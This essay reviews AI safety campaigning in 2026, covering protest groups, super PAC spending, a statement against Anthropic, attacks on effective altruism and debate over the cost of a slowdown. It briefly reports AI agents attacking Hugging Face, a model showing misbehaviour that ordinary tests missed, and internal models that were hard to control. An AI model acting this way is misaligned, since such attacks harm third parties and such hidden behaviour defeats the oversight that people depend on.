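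The point about factories and buildings is good, but it will become less true as methods improve and AI takes over research from those few thousand experts. The plan for China is weaker. Sabotage could provoke retaliation, and a campaign that made AI a top American priority might lead voters to demand that their country win the race.

Grace (2026) proposed a membership group, Firebell, in *Memo* the day before Wiblin's list appeared. People would join by endorsing a statement, not yet written, that AI poses a dire threat to humanity and that this is an emergency. They would mainly "make noise" and recruit others. Her suggestions included hosting dinners, talking to relatives at Thanksgiving, wearing bell earrings, ringing bells across a city at eight every evening, and ringing them outside AI companies that take a further step into danger. Members would have a private forum and perhaps a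 leaderboard of recruiters.

In 2021 Grace doubted that people need a fire alarm before they act, but she also pointed out that someone has to build alarms. Firebell would show people who are privately worried how many others feel the same. She wants a single short statement because that would keep the message from drifting and make the message easier to police.

Whether such a group becomes large depends on how many people each member recruits. If the average is r and r is below 1, the final membership is

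founders / (1 − r)

A group with 1,000 founders would grow to 2,000 members if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the group keeps growing until it runs out of willing people. A leaderboard that raises r slightly could therefore make the group much larger, but only if r is already close to 1.

Some evidence suggests that it would not be. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial from March 2026 in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Extinction came last, with 14 points out of 100. A month earlier PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk, had drawn about 300 people to its biggest protest so far. The trial and the protest both came before the events of the summer, which may have made people more receptive.

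PauseAI has a similar theory to Wiblin's but wants a permanent organisation to carry it out. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* sets out the group's aim of a worldwide constituency with enough political will to secure a lasting pause, and calls this probably decisive. *One year of PauseAI UK* is more modest about persuasion. It says that other groups already spend heavily on mass communication and that AI progress itself will probably do most to bring in new members, so the British branch concentrates on being the obvious place for worried people to go. On this view, campaigners have to build their organisations before a shock, when few people are interested. This is one reason Gates wanted donors to fund grassroots groups within weeks.

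Some donors were already seeking a wider audience before the summer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were turning to social-media creators, after wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, mainly on persuading elite institutions.

### Money in the midterm elections

Other campaigners used political action committees to try to influence who sat in Congress. Some of these were super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The theory is that politicians who support AI rules need protection from the industry's money, and that those who oppose the rules should expect to lose votes for it.

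The industry had started first, in 2025, when Leading the Future, a super PAC that set out to discourage AI regulation, launched with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) compared the two sides less than three weeks before the November vote.

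| Committee | Position | Money reported by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against most AI rules | $28.4 million spent, over $20 million left |
| Guardrails Alliance | For AI safety | $1.65 million in new donations, $1.2 million spent against Leading the Future's candidates |
| Tomorrow Together | For AI safety | $4 million of spending announced |
| Public First | For AI safety, backed by Anthropic | A further $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener |

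Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter. Conway's spokesman said the investor regretted giving to it, and Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. The committee even spent $200,000 supporting a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require a way to shut AI systems down.

Hashim and Irwin describe a safety coalition willing to outspend the industry. That may be true of the final weeks, but the safety spending in the table totals about $8.2 million, the same amount that Leading the Future spent against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

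The election money is also one reason people doubt the campaigners' independence. Anthropic is the main funder of Public First and could benefit from rules that it is better prepared than its competitors to follow. Some of Anthropic's fiercest critics on this point are in the AI safety movement.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

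According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the center gave three grounds for this: Anthropic describes self-improving AI as dangerous but presented it to investors as a core advantage, in February it dropped its promises to pause development unilaterally, and it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

People who seldom agree about AI signed the statement, including Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the prominent effective altruism critic Émile Torres, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Geoffrey Irving of Resolution also signed, so he was willing to criticise an AI company even though Resolution had received the largest AI safety grant from Coefficient Giving, a funder with AI investments. But signing a statement is much easier than campaigning to stop the company's training.

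If the statement reduces risk, it will do so by damaging Anthropic's reputation. If Anthropic seems no safer than its rivals, it may find it harder to recruit people who worry about AI, and officials may trust its advice less. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. It also reported that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering ever, so investors were not deterred.

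AI leaders say they cannot stop the race and can at least run it more safely than others would. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026), was not sure whether that justified taking part. But he argued that anyone who takes on building superintelligence must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By this standard, Anthropic's support for a slowdown counts in its favour only if the company works hard to bring one about.

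### The attacks on effective altruism

In mid-September the Department of War wrote on X, "Americanism, not effective altruism." The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology dangerous. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) gives two reasons for the hostility. The administration feared that regulation would help China catch up and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. Effective altruists were also a convenient target, since 70% of them lean left and most are young, white, male and highly educated.

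eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) collects attacks on the movement from the press and the White House. The New York Post called it a "wacky cult", the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel", and the White House accused it in a memo of caring more about shrimp than families. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called the organisations connected to it a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Welborn (2026) mocked a small protest that demanded emergency action.

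The most detailed accusation came from the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. In *INVESTIGATION*, Wang (2026) alleged that effective altruists had made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown and had exploited the Hugging Face attack, the July letter and Coxon's resignation to gain influence.

Much of what Wang lists is publicly documented. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the July letter, which about 1,300 employees signed. Guidelight's Page Hedley has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an effective altruist conference in 2016 and worked at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. His colleague Steven Adler donated to a political committee that gets most of its funds from Public First. Two members of Congress who introduced AI bills on 23 July, two days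 after the attack became public, had accepted donations from Anthropic.

Wang infers the concealed plan from these connections, but they are weak evidence for it. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of AI safety nonprofits have a funder or leader with ties to effective altruism. If two of them work on a letter together, the chance that both have such ties is 64% (0.8 × 0.8) even without a secret plan. If a secret plan would make the ties certain, discovering them multiplies the odds of a plan by 1/0.64, or about 1.6. Someone who thought a plan was 10% likely should raise that to about 15%.

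Messages from before July about how to exploit an incident would be much stronger evidence, as would instructions from funders or false statements about who organised the letter. The nonprofits did not hide their part in the letter, and Wang traced the connections mostly through public profiles, funding pages and election records. Wang is right that effective altruists and their allies coordinate and spend a great deal to influence opinion, and Wiblin and Grace publish their plans for doing so. But campaigners did not cause OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and the November statement is hard to reconcile with a plan to serve Anthropic.

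### How effective altruists replied

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism treated the attention as an opportunity. He told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misinterpret them, and that the movement could explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, head of Giving What We Can, was glad that the movement has no leader, although he admitted that this sometimes leaves nobody to tell its story.

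Robinson also denied that effective altruism is the same as AI safety, since global health had received much more money for many years. That is a fair account of the movement's history, but it may not hold for 2026 because Coefficient Giving's AI grants have grown so fast.

Olvera argued that critics were judging the movement by its loudest members. One wing of AI safety thinks AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone, but it does not speak for most of the field. MacAskill was disappointed by the book that made its case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many people now join AI safety without any interest in effective altruism. After talking with members of the loud wing, Olvera suspected that more of them believe in a smaller risk and "convey certainty to spur action", a practice much of the field considers dishonest.

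Nobody has measured how common this is, though Colbourn advised campaigners in 2023 to leave out caveats. If Olvera is right, the habit gives critics a legitimate complaint. But the quieter members' views may not reassure the public much. Hubinger's estimate is far below 50%, but most people would still be alarmed by a 10% chance of everyone dying within ten years.

### What a slowdown would cost

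Matthew Barnett, who had bet against the fire alarm post in 2022, made a much more serious objection than any of the political attacks. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett 2026), published in January, argues that slowing AI would cause a great many deaths. Barnett expects advanced AI to speed up medical progress and make billions of people richer. He estimates that if it arrives ten years later, nearly a billion people will die of disease and old age who might otherwise have lived.

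He accepts some trades. He would delay AI by a year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would not delay it by ten years to cut the risk by one. His figures imply a rule for cases in between. A billion deaths in ten years is about 100 million a year, and one percentage point of extinction risk represents 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than

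100 million / 80 million = 1.25 percentage points

If the risk is about 10%, as Hubinger estimates, a one-year delay would have to remove about an eighth of it to be worthwhile. At a risk of 1%, even eliminating the danger would not justify a year's delay. If AI would prevent only half of those deaths, the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay falls to about 0.6 percentage points.

Longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future, reject this way of counting. Bostrom estimated that the future could hold far more than 10^23 human lives. If those lives count as much as present ones, saving a billion people today is worth no more than cutting the chance of extinction by one part in 100 trillion (10^9 / 10^23).

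Barnett replies that this argument works for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, while AI systems that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation and spread through space. That would be a disaster for 8 billion people, but intelligent life would continue. He also thinks nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and that people would laugh at this kind of reasoning if it were applied to housing or war.

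A longtermist can answer that some effects last much longer than those of a housing law. Human extinction would be permanent, and the goals of the AI systems that replaced humanity could shape everything afterwards. The commenter Charlie Guthmann compared this to trying to predict, five million years ago, what would happen to chimpanzees. Nobody could have foreseen the details, but someone who knew that humans were coming might have guessed that they would dominate and that chimpanzees would decline. Guthmann also doubted that an AI that had wiped out humanity would use the universe's resources in ways he would value.

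Barnett wants proof that a delay would make the future permanently better instead of producing the same future a few years later. A delay would make it better if researchers used the time to work out how to give AI systems good goals. They might not succeed, so even the longtermist case for a delay depends on what people would do with the extra time.

Barnett thinks they would achieve little. Like Belrose, he believes that technologies become safer through use, citing aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia. Another commenter, titotal, agreed that people learn from using a technology but pointed out that faster change leaves them less time to learn. Barnett also wrote that the idea of AI systems only pretending to be aligned had hardly any support beyond being logically possible. That was too strong even in January, because the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already uncovered misbehaviour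 that ordinary tests missed. The July attack is further evidence that good behaviour with ordinary users does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

### Did the alarm change anything?

In a Politico poll that Forlini reported in September, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues had already found that about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. The questions differ, so the polls cannot show that concern rose, but they suggest that most of the public was worried before the campaign began.

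Public attention changed much more. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, interest in AI risk surged after Coxon's post and grew again when the chief executives spoke. Coxon's resignation is the clearest case of one person's warning reaching the public, but it came seven weeks after the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack and might have drawn far less notice in a quieter year. The attention had not made AI a top priority for voters by late November, which is why Wiblin wrote his list. The attacks on effective altruism do not seem to have made people less worried, though one poll cannot show what they would have thought without the attacks.

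Officials now also discuss AI dangers they had recently mocked, but President Trump has not accepted the campaigners' main demand. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". His new Super Intelligence Force first met in October. It commissioned a report on the risks of AI, including losing control of models, and asked Michael, who had called effective altruism dangerous, to set up a way of reporting incidents. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

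Progress in Washington was probably due mostly to events. When Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, he cited the Hugging Face attack as proof that the danger was no longer theoretical. Hashim and Irwin also blame Leading the Future's troubles mainly on its failure to anticipate the rogue AI incidents and the public's reaction. Campaigners can claim some credit for having proposals and organisations ready.

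Campaigners have a better claim to influence in Britain. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described growing support among politicians in London for treating AI as a security threat. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading the effort through the campaign group ControlAI, which had been lobbying parliamentarians before the attack. This is evidence that campaigners influenced what politicians say, but British politicians have little control over American AI companies.

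The largest concession from a company came on 30 November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause came twelve days after the November statement and six days after Axios reported that the company's strongest internal models had been hard to control. It is unclear from the timing whether public pressure, the models' behaviour or both led to the decision. The pause falls short of what the signatories wanted, because Anthropic can keep using unreleased models to build better ones.
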